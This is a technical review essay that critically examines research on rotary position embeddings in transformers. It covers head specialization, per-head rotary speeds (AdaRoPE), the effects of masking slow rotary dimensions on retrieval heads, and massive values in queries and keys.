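The comparison with other encodings is weaker than it looks, because the evidence that RoPE is special comes largely from comparing it with absolute positions on one task. Gu and colleagues point out that the model without position encoding had no dominant head, but its accuracy was only 3.51%, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. The same objection applies to T5 biases and, to a lesser extent, ALiBi. The model with absolute positions learned the task reasonably well. Some of its early heads mattered and others didn't, but no single head stood out as one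 did under RoPE.

### Changing which heads rotate

Gu and colleagues next applied RoPE to fewer and fewer heads and left the rest without position encoding. Accuracy stayed close to its best level with only one or two rotary heads. They see this result as part of the explanation for the deposit pattern, because once one head has learned to measure the distance, there is no benefit in the others learning it too.

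This is plausible, but it implies that the task matters as much as the encoding. The model only has to find one relation between two words, which one head can do. A text in which several relations matter at once would give several heads something to learn. The dominant head's layer also varied in these experiments. When only some heads used RoPE, it sometimes appeared in the second or third layer, and the first layer sometimes had none.

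The researchers also added absolute position vectors to the input of a RoPE model. The heads in the first layer then contributed more evenly, but a dominant head appeared in a later layer. To test whether the model still used the added vectors, the researchers removed them from the residual stream at each layer and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. After the second layer, the damage was the same. In a model with only absolute positions, removing the position vectors did more damage than removing random ones at every layer. RoPE seems to have made the added vectors unnecessary after the first two layers.

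The last test replaced ordinary attention with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which each head has some dimensions that rotate and others that don't. No single head was indispensable any more:

| Model | Distance task | Counting task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| MLA | 88.34% | 97.41% |
| No position encoding | 3.51% | 77.69% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that mixing rotated and unrotated dimensions prevents over-specialization. But MLA also compresses keys and values, and their version had a different number of heads. On counting, a model without position encoding scored about 20 points below MLA, even though it has no rotation either. Removing the harm from rotation therefore can't explain the whole improvement, which suggests that the other changes matter too. Partial rotation in otherwise ordinary heads, as in Pythia,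 would have better isolated the effect of mixing.

### The gradient argument and its assumptions

Gu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which one head gets a small lead early in training and the lead grows as the learning signal passes back through the layers.

The argument starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to one attention score. Let A be the weight that the head gives the relevant token, and let Λ measure how the loss would change if the head's output moved towards that token's value vector. For any softmax head,

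gradient = A · (Λ − average of Λ over all tokens, weighted by attention)

The researchers assume that Λ is at least some positive number η in every training example. They limit the size of the average to Cχ. Here C is a ceiling built from the largest possible values and loss gradients, and χ is the greatest length of any row of attention weights. If a is the smallest weight the relevant token gets, then the gradients of N examples with the same distance add up to at least

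N · (aη − Cχ)

When this is positive, the examples reinforce one another and give the head what the paper calls a "seed". But the condition as published, aη > Cχ, can never hold. A row of weights is at least as long as its largest entry, so a can't exceed χ, and C is by definition at least as large as η. A tighter version of the same step works, using only the row concerned. The gradient is then positive if η is greater than C times that row's length. For attention spread evenly over 128 tokens, the length is 0.088, so a fairly weak signal would be enough.

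Even the repaired step doesn't involve rotation, so it applies to ALiBi as much as to RoPE. The contrast between them has to come from the next step, a proof that ALiBi's gradients can cancel. The proof uses a vector t that the query and key matrices map to zero but the value matrix does not. Adding t to a token in one example and subtracting it in another gives both examples the same attention weights but learning signals with opposite signs.

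RoPE allows the same construction, because rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero. The RoPE analysis rules it out by assuming that Λ is always positive, an assumption the ALiBi analysis doesn't make. The proof also shows only that some set of examples cancels, which is only weak evidence about the sets a model would see.

In the final step, the useful part of the gradient grows relative to the rest by a factor γ at each layer on the way back to the input:

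γ = (1 − α)(1 + β) / (1 + α)

The number α measures how much a layer can stretch or shrink a gradient, and β is the advantage of the useful direction. The theorem requires γ to be above 1, which means β must be above 0.22 when α = 0.1, but the supporting lemma guarantees only that β isn't negative. The first and last layers also have separate weights, and the proof doesn't explain why a leading head in the last should produce one in the first.

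The mathematics therefore doesn't show that rotation causes the deposit pattern. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is idealized, and the evidence for their explanation comes from the experiments.

### Heads that specialise without RoPE

Nobody has yet shown a deposit head in a large language model trained on ordinary text. Gu and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks, and other researchers' measurements of larger models suggest a less extreme concentration. Gemma 7B has at least two positional heads in its first layer. Cheng and colleagues found heads that attend at fixed distances from 0 to 4 tokens, so even short-range positional work involves several heads. Each distance could still have one dominant head, which would be a weaker form of the pattern, but attention maps can't show whether other heads could take over its role.

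It is also uncertain whether specialization starts in the first layer of a language model. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared the attention heads of Pythia-1.4B during training with features predicted from the early gradients. Heads in layer 13 diverged sooner than heads in layers 2 and 24. This measure differs from the damage after removal, so the result doesn't refute Gu and colleagues, but it doesn't support a general rule that specialization starts in the lowest layers.

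RoPE affects how positional heads work. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a positive association (0.42 to 0.53) between a measure of rotary phase and how strongly heads in RoPE models attend to the previous token. In GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which use learned absolute positions, the same calculation with made-up rotary pairs gave no significant association. These models also have previous-token heads, so RoPE isn't necessary for such heads to form.

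Heads also specialise for reasons other than rotary embeddings. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, found that heads for grammatical relations appear in BERT as the amount of training data increases. In a simplified model that they solved exactly, specialisation begins abruptly at certain amounts of data and can proceed through a series of such transitions, from stronger features to weaker ones. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* describes a similar sequence over training time, in which specialised heads appear in stages.

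*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a third example, using a model with one layer, three heads and absolute positions. During training, one head came to track the subject of a statement and another the relation. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on a new task, the same heads took on new functions.

These results make it unlikely that RoPE is the main reason heads specialise, though it may still affect how many heads share a function. The deposit pattern involves positional processing in early layers, whereas the heads whose removal destroys recall mostly match content. Even if large models had deposit heads, that alone wouldn't explain why so few heads retrieve facts.

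### Positional and symbolic heads as they form

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained two rotary transformers to watch both types of head develop. Each model had 12 layers with one head per layer. Throughout training, they scored the heads with the measures from the group's 2025 study, which compare a head's attention before and after tokens swap places.

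The models learned to follow chains of up to four steps in sequences of 17 tokens. In the number task, if the last token was 2, the model had to go back two places. If the token there was 6, it had to go back six more, and so on until it reached a letter, which was the answer. In the letter task, each token was a pair of characters. If the last token was "fc", the model had to find an earlier token beginning with "c". If that was "ca", it had to find one beginning with "a", and so on until it reached a pair such as "a4".

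At the start of training, every head scored high on both measures, as expected from nearly uniform attention. By the time accuracy peaked, the heads had become "pure", scoring high on one measure and low on the other. The letter task produced only symbolic heads, while the number task produced both types. In the number task, positional heads followed the steps and symbolic heads carried the answer up to the last layer.

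The heads' rotary speeds match this division. The average speed, weighted by each pair's contribution to attention, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the number model's first four layers and about 0.005 in its last seven. In the letter model, it was 0.087 in the first layer and at most 0.012 in the others.

The number model learned one-step problems first, then two, three and four steps, and its positional heads appeared one after another. The letter model learned chains of all lengths at nearly the same time, when the head in its last layer became symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues argue that every answer in the letter model had to pass through this head, which would make it a bottleneck. However, they didn't remove any heads to check this, and they trained only one model per task.

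A more basic limit for studying imbalance is that each layer has only one head, so no other head in the layer could learn the same function instead, share it or replace that head. The experiment shows that training under RoPE can produce clearly positional and symbolic heads, but it can't show whether RoPE causes one of 16 heads to perform a function that the others could have performed.

### How one rotating pair can index or retrieve

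Urrutia and colleagues also hand-built heads that perform a single step of each task, using one rotary pair that turns by θ per token.

The indexing head works like the one-layer index models in the 2025 study: all the keys are the same, and the query's angle encodes where to look, in this case s places back. With vectors of length 1, a token at distance r scores

cos((r − s)θ)

This is highest when r = s. The value matrix copies the token only if it is a letter.

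For retrieval, each letter has its own direction, with the directions spaced evenly around a circle. With eight letters, neighbours are ω = 2π/8 apart, or 0.785 radians. The score of a token whose letter is k places away from the wanted one is

cos(kω + rθ)

If the rotation is slow enough, a matching letter gets the highest score at every distance up to a chosen limit. Urrutia and colleagues also proved that a purely symbolic head can't do the indexing and a purely positional head can't do the retrieval. In their trained number model, the keys and queries of an early layer were arranged much like those in the indexing construction.

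The two designs behave differently on longer texts. Urrutia and colleagues define the "discrepancy" as the largest lead that the top-scoring token can have over the runner-up in any text of length n. For their constructions, they proved these upper limits:

indexing: the smaller of 1 − cos θ and 2π²/n²

retrieval: 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

The first limit follows from packing angles into a circle. Among the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, …, nθ, at least two, say iθ and jθ with i < j, must lie within 2π/n of each other on the circle. Two tokens j − i places apart therefore get nearly the same rotation.

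The number model's speed of 0.866 radians per token shows how this can go wrong. In a 17-token sequence, the highest-scoring wrong token is seven places from the right one and gets 97.6% of its score. In a longer sequence, a token 29 places before the right one gets 99.98% of its score, because 29 steps make almost exactly four full turns.

At n = 100, the lead can be at most 0.002 for indexing. For retrieval, it can be at most 0.13 with θ = 0.0027, the average speed in one layer of the letter model. Without rotation, the retrieval lead wouldn't shrink as the text grew, but the right token would still get a smaller share of the attention.

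To test this, the researchers added tokens at the beginning of the sequence, which left the answer the same distance from the end. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy in sequences of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely handled longer sequences. The theory predicted this order but underestimated retrieval. At θ = 0.0027, its limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens. The trained model has 64 rotary pairs per head instead of one, which probably gives it other ways to keep the right token ahead. The test measured resistance to distant distractors, not retrieval from a long distance, because the answer never moved further away.

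### The same tasks in commercial models

Urrutia and colleagues then gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial language models, with reasoning switched off. Here the answer could be anywhere in the list. The shares of correct answers were:

| Tokens in the list | GPT-5.4: number / letter | GPT-5.5: number / letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7: number / letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
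| 32 | 0.45 / 0.99 | 0.23 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.06 / 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.06 / 0.40 | 0.04 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.80 |

The models were much better at finding a matching letter than at counting back a given number of places. The choice of models exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers kept only models that scored at least 85% on the letter task with 16 tokens and required no minimum score on the number task.

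The results show how the models answered, but not what their attention heads did. The developers haven't published the models' architectures, so something other than rotary embeddings could explain the difference. Ordinary text contains many matching words and seldom requires counting back 47 tokens. That alone might produce the same gap under any position encoding.

### Letting each head choose its speeds

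If heads have such different needs, giving them all the same set of rotary speeds might waste some of their dimensions. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn its own set. In models with grouped-query attention, heads that share keys also share the learned speeds.

The first experiment trained a single head to decide whether a "needle" token lay inside a window of positions, for example the 32 positions around a given distance. With ordinary RoPE and four rotary pairs, the head relied almost entirely on one pair for this window. It used slower pairs for wider windows. With learned rotation speeds, the head used all four pairs and was more accurate.

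A theorem explains part of this. Suppose a head's score for the needle is a sum of cosines, and M is the average speed of its pairs, weighted by how strongly the head uses them. The score can't change faster than M allows. If it has to drop just outside a window of width W, over a stretch of rW/2 tokens, then M must be at least

C₁ / (rW/2 + 1)

where C₁ doesn't depend on the window. Narrow windows with sharp edges therefore need fast pairs.

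Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on M, using the fact that fast cosines average out over a wide window. But if any of the head's pairs is fast, the limit includes a constant that doesn't shrink as the window grows. Standard RoPE heads always have fast pairs, so the theorem doesn't prove that a wide window in these heads must rely on slow pairs. The theorem's title presents it as a proof that each head needs its own speeds, which is too strong, because a standard head already has a wide range of speeds and can leave some unused. The dimensions for those speeds would then sit idle, and how much that matters is an empirical question.

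AdaRoPE also lets each head learn how strongly to sharpen its attention in longer texts. A retrieval head has to keep its weight on one token. If a text grows from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, that token's score must lead the others by about 2.1 more points to keep the same share of the attention. A head that averages information over the whole text needs to keep its attention spread out, since sharpening would make it ignore most of what it should summarize. Multiplying every head's scores by the same factor therefore can't suit both kinds of head. In Llama-3-8B, one first-layer head effectively attended to several hundred tokens, and more as the text grew, while a head near the top stayed at one or two.

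### Gains in ordinary training

Wang and colleagues trained models of four designs on educational web text. The table gives the average loss at the end of training, in nats:

| Model | RoPE | p-RoPE | AdaRoPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama design, 430 million parameters | 2.692 | 2.686 | 2.663 |
| Llama design, 1.3 billion | 2.452 | 2.444 | 2.442 |
| OLMoE, 2.7 billion (0.4 billion active per token) | 2.725 | 2.718 | 2.717 |
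| Qwen3 design with gated attention, 430 million | 2.671 | 2.659 | 2.656 |

On average, AdaRoPE lowered the loss by 0.016 compared with RoPE, which is about 1.6% in perplexity, and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.91 points. In three of the four models, p-RoPE achieved at least 80% of the reduction in loss by stopping some of the rotation in every head, without adapting to individual heads. Most of the improvement in those models therefore doesn't need head-specific speeds. AdaRoPE's lead over p-RoPE was larger on the benchmarks, at 1.17 and 1.44 points in the two biggest models.

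The best evidence for treating heads individually comes from the smallest Llama model. When all heads shared one learned set of speeds but kept their own sharpening, the loss rose from 2.663 to 2.685. Removing the sharpening but keeping individual speeds raised it almost as much, to 2.683. The two parts seem to work better together, but Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much of these differences is due to chance.

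The learned speeds became slower with depth, which fits the pattern in trained RoPE models, where early heads handle local order and later heads match content. In one layer 2 head the fast pairs became faster, and in one layer 4 head the slow pairs became slower. With learned speeds, heads spread their scores more evenly over their pairs than under RoPE or p-RoPE. A uniform schedule therefore leaves some dimensions underused, but this worsens average prediction only slightly.

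### Gains in longer contexts

Individual speeds matter more when a model has to handle texts longer than those it trained on. Wang and colleagues extended two models from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens by training only the speeds and sharpening factors, on 100 samples from a collection of books. They left every other weight unchanged and compared the result with YaRN, which applies one rule to all heads. The scores are averages on RULER, a set of long-context tests:

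| Model and method | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, YaRN | 75.76 | 71.10 | 66.84 | 12.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdaRoPE | 82.07 | 77.86 | 70.55 | 51.87 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, YaRN | 24.73 | 18.41 | 14.64 | 11.49 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, AdaRoPE with shared speeds | 25.75 | 16.79 | 16.87 | 10.70 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, AdaRoPE | 30.07 | 24.16 | 20.21 | 15.83 |

The comparison with YaRN isn't quite even, because AdaRoPE could learn from 100 samples and YaRN couldn't. The version with shared speeds is the better control because it learned from the same samples as AdaRoPE. It did about as well as YaRN, so AdaRoPE's advantage in SmolLM2 depends on letting heads use different speeds. At the original length, AdaRoPE still performed much worse than the unmodified SmolLM2, which scores 48.50.

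AdaRoPE kept its advantage at the longest length, 64,000 tokens, after the weights of both versions of Llama-3-8B were also trained on the books. It scored 69.09, and YaRN scored 61.60.

These experiments don't measure how badly a model does without a given head, but a follow-up in the smaller SmolLM2-135M comes close. Wang and colleagues restored one head at a time to its old speeds and sharpening and measured the loss on long texts. Resetting most heads made almost no difference, but resetting a few made a clear one, and the head with the highest retrieval score was among the most sensitive. But no single reset undid more than a modest part of AdaRoPE's advantage over YaRN. Performance on long texts evidently depends more on the rotary settings of a few heads than on those of the rest, while most of the gain comes from many heads changing together.

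## Deleting rotary frequencies inside retrieval heads

Wang and colleagues reset a head's rotation speeds but kept all of its dimensions. Chiang and Yogatama ran a harsher test on several language models, deleting some of the dimensions and measuring what the models could no longer do. If retrieval heads depend on slow rotation, deleting the slow dimensions should destroy recall, while deleting the fast ones should hardly matter. Before this test, they ran a small experiment on how a head learns to use its dimensions under RoPE.

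### Why a content head neglects its fast dimensions

In the small experiment, Chiang and Yogatama trained a set of queries, keys and values directly, without text, so that each query would retrieve its own value from any random selection of the key-value pairs. One version applied RoPE to the keys, and the other had no position encoding.

With RoPE, training made the fast-rotating dimensions of the queries and keys smaller than the slow-rotating ones. Removing the fastest dimensions after training hardly changed the loss, but removing the slowest raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE.

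The cosines in the attention score explain why. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions and a rotary base of 10,000, and a match can be anywhere from 0 to 4,096 tokens back. If the query and key start out aligned, the slowest pair's cosine averages 0.96 over that range, while the cosine for pair 32, in the middle of the spectrum, averages almost exactly zero. A fast pair raises the match's score at some distances and lowers it at others, so the head works best if training shrinks that pair's contribution.

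The task never depends on order, however, so the fast dimensions were no use for it. The experiment shows that a head will barely use them if it has to match content at unpredictable distances, whereas a previous-token head has to attend at a fixed distance whatever the content.

### Masking dimensions in four language models

Chiang and Yogatama then examined the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B, whose heads all have 128 dimensions. To find out which dimensions a head uses, they trained a mask u, with a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the query q, to minimize

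‖output with q − output with masked q‖² + (1/128) Σᵢ uᵢ

The first term keeps the head's output the same, and the second pushes the mask towards zero. Slow dimensions kept higher mask values on average. Switching off every dimension with a value below 0.5 changed accuracy on long-text questions by less than 1.4 percentage points.

A dimension can affect a head's output without helping the model answer correctly, so Chiang and Yogatama also masked chosen dimensions and measured accuracy. They did this in heads that gave more than half of their attention to the instructions and documents while processing the question and answer. They also added a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions about 20 documents, on passkey recall, and on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

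| Model | Task | Nothing masked | 32 fastest | 16 slowest | 32 slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 documents | 54.1 | 53.4 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| | Passkey | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| | GSM8K | 59.7 | 59.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 documents | 58.7 | 56.5 | 19.9 | 0.6 |
| | Passkey | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| | GSM8K | 81.8 | 72.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20 documents | 56.7 | 56.9 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
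| | Passkey | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| | GSM8K | 64.6 | 61.6 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| OLMo 32B | 20 documents | 78.0 | 79.1 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| | Passkey | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| | GSM8K | 83.3 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 21.8 |

Masking the 32 fastest dimensions did little harm, except on GSM8K in Qwen2.5, while masking the slowest severely damaged performance in almost every case. The passkey results for the OLMo models are hard to interpret because the intact models recalled only 20% of the passkeys.

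In two of the three smaller models, the damage depended on how far the answer was from the question. With the 16 slowest dimensions masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first of the 20 documents, the furthest from the question. When it was in the last, accuracy rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%. OLMo-2-7B showed a similar but weaker pattern, while Qwen2.5 scored about 20% wherever the answer was. Chiang and Yogatama concluded in their preprint that slow dimensions matter more for attention over long distances than over shorter ones. The GSM8K test they added for the published version makes this doubtful, because Llama lost nearly all its accuracy even though the problems are short.

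The GSM8K collapse may also mean that the masking damaged the models in general. A head can give more than half its attention to the documents without retrieving anything, so the selection probably included heads with other functions. Chiang and Yogatama didn't mask random dimensions, or the same dimensions in other heads, which would have shown how specific the damage was.

### Retrieval heads and the size of the base

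Bayram added both controls in 2026, in a study of two hypotheses. The prevention hypothesis is that models with a higher RoPE base form fewer retrieval heads. The degradation hypothesis is that retrieval relies on the dimensions with the largest query weights, so deleting the dimensions with the smallest weights does no harm.

To test the first, Bayram gave four models the same passphrase tests. A head counted as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight fell on the passphrase sentence in more than 10% of the tests, at the point where the model was about to answer. The last two columns compare the average size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads. The difference is in standard deviations:

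| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads | Difference in query weights | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% | +0.47 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% | +0.07 | 0.9998 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% | +0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% | −0.49 | 0.0003 |

The model with the lowest base has the fewest retrieval heads, the opposite of what the prevention hypothesis predicts. Repeating the test with other random samples gave 33 to 42 heads in Llama 2 and 47 to 50 in Llama 3.1. But the models also differ in training data and tokenizer, and some share keys between heads. OLMo-2 and Llama 3.1 have the same base, yet one has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as the other, so factors other than the base evidently matter a great deal.

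The counts also give weak evidence on whether a shortage of slow dimensions keeps retrieval heads rare. Llama 3.1's higher base gives each head 14 more pairs that don't complete a turn within 4,096 tokens. Yet the model has only about a third more retrieval heads than Llama 2 on average, and other differences between the models could account for that. This comparison doesn't suggest that slow pairs are the main limit.

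### Comparing heads within layers

The p-values in the table come from a layer-clustered test because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and so aren't independent. If retrieval heads happen to be in layers where all heads have large query weights, a plain comparison can make a property of the layer look like a property of the retrieval heads. Bayram shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" within each layer 10,000 times and compared the real difference with the differences from the shuffled labels. For Llama 2, a plain t-test gave a p-value of 0.000007, which would normally be very strong evidence, but the layer-clustered test gave 0.43.

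The p-value of 0.9998 for Llama 3.1 suggests that almost every shuffle produced a larger difference than the real labels did. Bayram interprets it as no effect, but a p-value so close to 1 is about as unlikely by chance as one so close to 0. Retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 probably have smaller query weights than other heads in their own layers, and the layers they are in hide this. The correlation within layers also suggests this, at −0.15, compared with −0.21 in Qwen2.5. Llama 3.1 may therefore resemble Qwen2.5 rather than being neutral.

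OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 still differ in sign, so retrieval heads don't have consistently larger or smaller query weights across models. The sign may not mean much, because doubling a head's queries and halving its keys leaves its attention scores unchanged. The size of the query weights alone therefore doesn't measure how strongly a head attends to anything. Deleting dimensions is a better test of which ones matter.

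### Removing slow dimensions step by step

When Bayram knocked out whole heads, recall fell to zero in OLMo-2 but only partway in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered Qwen's recall from 100% to 58%, while zeroing 58 random heads had no effect.

For the finer test, Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 heads of OLMo-2-7B with the highest retrieval scores. The texts were 4,096 tokens long, with the passphrase halfway through. Recall fell as follows:

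| Dimensions zeroed in each head, out of 128 | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7.0% | 37.5% |

The steep fall in recall between deleting the 16 slowest dimensions and deleting the 32 slowest suggests that the match is spread over a band of slow dimensions, not all of which are needed. Deleting 64 random dimensions also removes, on average, 16 of the slowest 32. Recall after that deletion was 37.5%, much lower than the 88.5% after deleting only the 16 slowest, so the heads must also use other dimensions.

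In control runs, zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions, or the 16 with the largest query weights, left recall at 100%, which contradicts the degradation hypothesis. Zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers also had no effect. In 23 of the 200 texts, the model answered correctly without the fast dimensions but not without the slow ones, and the reverse never happened. If the two deletions were equally harmful, a result this one-sided would occur about one time in four million. Two further runs with different random samples gave recall of 86% and 91% without the 16 slowest.

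The effect was much larger in Qwen2.5-7B, where the same deletion lowered recall to an average of 31% over three runs. It was also less specific. Zeroing the slow dimensions in other heads lowered recall to 92%, and zeroing them in the retrieval heads raised perplexity on plain text by about 10%, compared with 0.9% in OLMo-2. Slow dimensions in Qwen2.5 therefore matter for ordinary prediction too, which fits Chiang and Yogatama's GSM8K results. In a single run with texts of 8,192 tokens, Qwen's recall fell to 22%, compared with 28% for the same sample and heads at 4,096 tokens.

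Both perplexity figures come from zeroing 16 dimensions. OLMo-2's recall collapses when 32 are zeroed, and the figures don't show whether it still predicts text well at that point.

The loss of recall is more likely due to the slow dimensions' role in matching content than to their encoding of long-range position, which is Bayram's explanation. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, even the fastest of the 32 deleted dimensions rotate by only about 12 degrees over the whole text and about 6 degrees over the distance to the passphrase. Their contribution to the attention score is nearly the same wherever the passphrase is, so they carry little information about its position. They are well suited to matching the question with the passphrase sentence.

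### When too few heads are patched

Bayram first tried the test on Mistral-7B with 30 heads and found almost no effect. The explanation turned out to be that Mistral has 97 retrieval heads by the same criterion, so two thirds of them were still intact. The next table shows how many percentage points lower recall was without the slow dimensions than without the fast ones:

| Model | Retrieval heads found | About 30% of them changed | Half or slightly more | All |
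| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 4.5 | 58.5 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 69.0 |

Changing 51 heads of Qwen2.5-14B instead of 30 made the effect 13 times as large, as expected if the untouched heads can compensate for the damaged ones until too few are left. The result also means that a test on a fixed number of heads can't rule out that a model depends on its slow dimensions.

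Deleting slow dimensions in half the detected heads lowered recall in all five models Bayram tested, by 12.5 to 72 points. The fifth model, Gemma-2-9B, has 256 dimensions per head, so Bayram zeroed 32 in each to keep the proportion the same as in the other models. The sizes of these drops can't be compared between models because they depend on how well the detector finds the relevant heads.

A detector can badly misidentify retrieval heads, as it did in Mistral. In one run, zeroing the slow dimensions in the heads it chose lowered recall by 14 points, while doing the same in the control heads eliminated recall. In a second run, the control deletion left recall at 58.5%. Bayram then chose heads with a stricter score, based on how much attention goes from the correct answer's tokens to the passphrase. Deleting the slow dimensions in these heads eliminated recall in Mistral, while deleting them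 in the control heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, deleting the slow dimensions in the heads chosen by the stricter score also eliminated recall, although these heads overlapped with the original list by only 14%.

These results support Bayram's conclusion, but they need repeating. Bayram reran only two of the five models with the stricter score, once each, and got the clean result in Mistral by changing the detector after a control had failed. The study is a single-author preprint, and Bayram notes that no second researcher had reproduced it. The strongest evidence comes from three runs each on OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and from Chiang and Yogatama's separate finding that masking slow dimensions does far more harm than masking fast ones.

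### An unexplained count in the OLMo-2 checkpoints

OLMo-2's developers released versions of the model from different stages of training, and Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 of them. The count stayed at around 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. In Bayram's other runs, however, the finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads.

Bayram explains that the counts depend on the text lengths and the threshold, and lists the settings and counts for the other runs. The list omits the checkpoint run, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. The settings may have differed, although Bayram describes the method as the same. The checkpoints come only from the first stage of pretraining, so some heads may instead have stopped retrieving during later training. That would be surprising, because Wu and colleagues found that further training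 hardly changes which heads retrieve.

The number of retrieval heads may also be unstable. One late checkpoint had only 112, while neighbouring checkpoints had 300 to 400. If many heads score close to the threshold, a small change in the model could move hundreds of them across it.

The checkpoints don't support Bayram's claim that retrieval heads first appear late and abruptly in training, because the earliest checkpoint, after 84 billion tokens, already had about as many as the finished model. The later surplus still needs explaining.

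### Massive values

Slow dimensions also contain most of the unusually large entries in queries and keys. In Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, a dimension counts as massive if its size, summed over a text, is more than five times the average for its head:

√(Σₜ qₜ,d²) > 5 · average over all dimensions of the head

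Here qₜ,d is the entry in dimension d of the query at token t. The same rule applies to keys. Massive values occurred at nearly the same dimensions in different heads. As in Gemma 7B, the value vectors had no such pattern.

To find out what these entries do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest ones with an average value while the model read its prompt, but not while it wrote the answer. They compared tasks that depend on the prompt with tasks that depend on stored facts. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent:

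| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passkey in up to 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

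Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are crucial for understanding the prompt but much less important for recalling stored knowledge. They support this with a further test in which they gave models false statements. For example, they told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom and asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact models answered such questions correctly about half the time, while models with disrupted massive values did clearly better, presumably because they relied less on the false statement.

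Disrupting massive values harms both kinds of task, though it harms the prompt-based ones more, so the contrast is less clean than the table suggests. Guessing whether a film review is positive or negative would be right about half the time, so scores of 2% to 11% mean that the disrupted models mostly failed to give a usable answer. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on the reviews rose to about 80, and its output became highly repetitive. The questions about cities also have two possible answers, and on these the models lost between a quarter and almost half of their accuracy above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

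As their main control, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries, which had almost no effect. But entries near zero contribute little to the attention score, so replacing them was almost certain to be harmless. Replacing other fairly large entries would have been a stronger control. Bayram came closer to this by deleting the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights, which did not harm recall. That doesn't directly contradict Jin and colleagues' result, because an entry's size depends on the residual vector as well as the weights, and Bayram changed only 30 heads.

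### Where the large slow dimensions come from

Massive values are present in the queries and keys before rotation, so they form during training. Jin and colleagues found them concentrated in particular dimensions in every RoPE model they examined, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE. They conclude that RoPE causes the concentration, but the models also differ in other ways. RoPE can't be the only cause, since Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues found concentrated dimensions even in layers without position encoding.

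Jonasson proposes a reason why slow pairs grow rather than fast ones. In long texts, the fast pairs of a head that attends to nearby tokens eventually come back into alignment and raise the scores of distant tokens. A large slow pair can keep those scores down if it contributes less at every greater distance than at distance zero. Jonasson calls such a pair a "rotary offset feature".

The conditions follow from one cosine. Let A be the angle between the query and key before rotation, between 0 and π, ω the rotation speed and P the context length. At distance r the pair contributes in proportion to cos(A + rω). This falls until the total angle reaches π, then rises, and regains its starting value at 2π − A. To stay below that value throughout the context, the pair must turn by less than 2π − 2A, so

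ω < 2π/P and A < π − Pω/2

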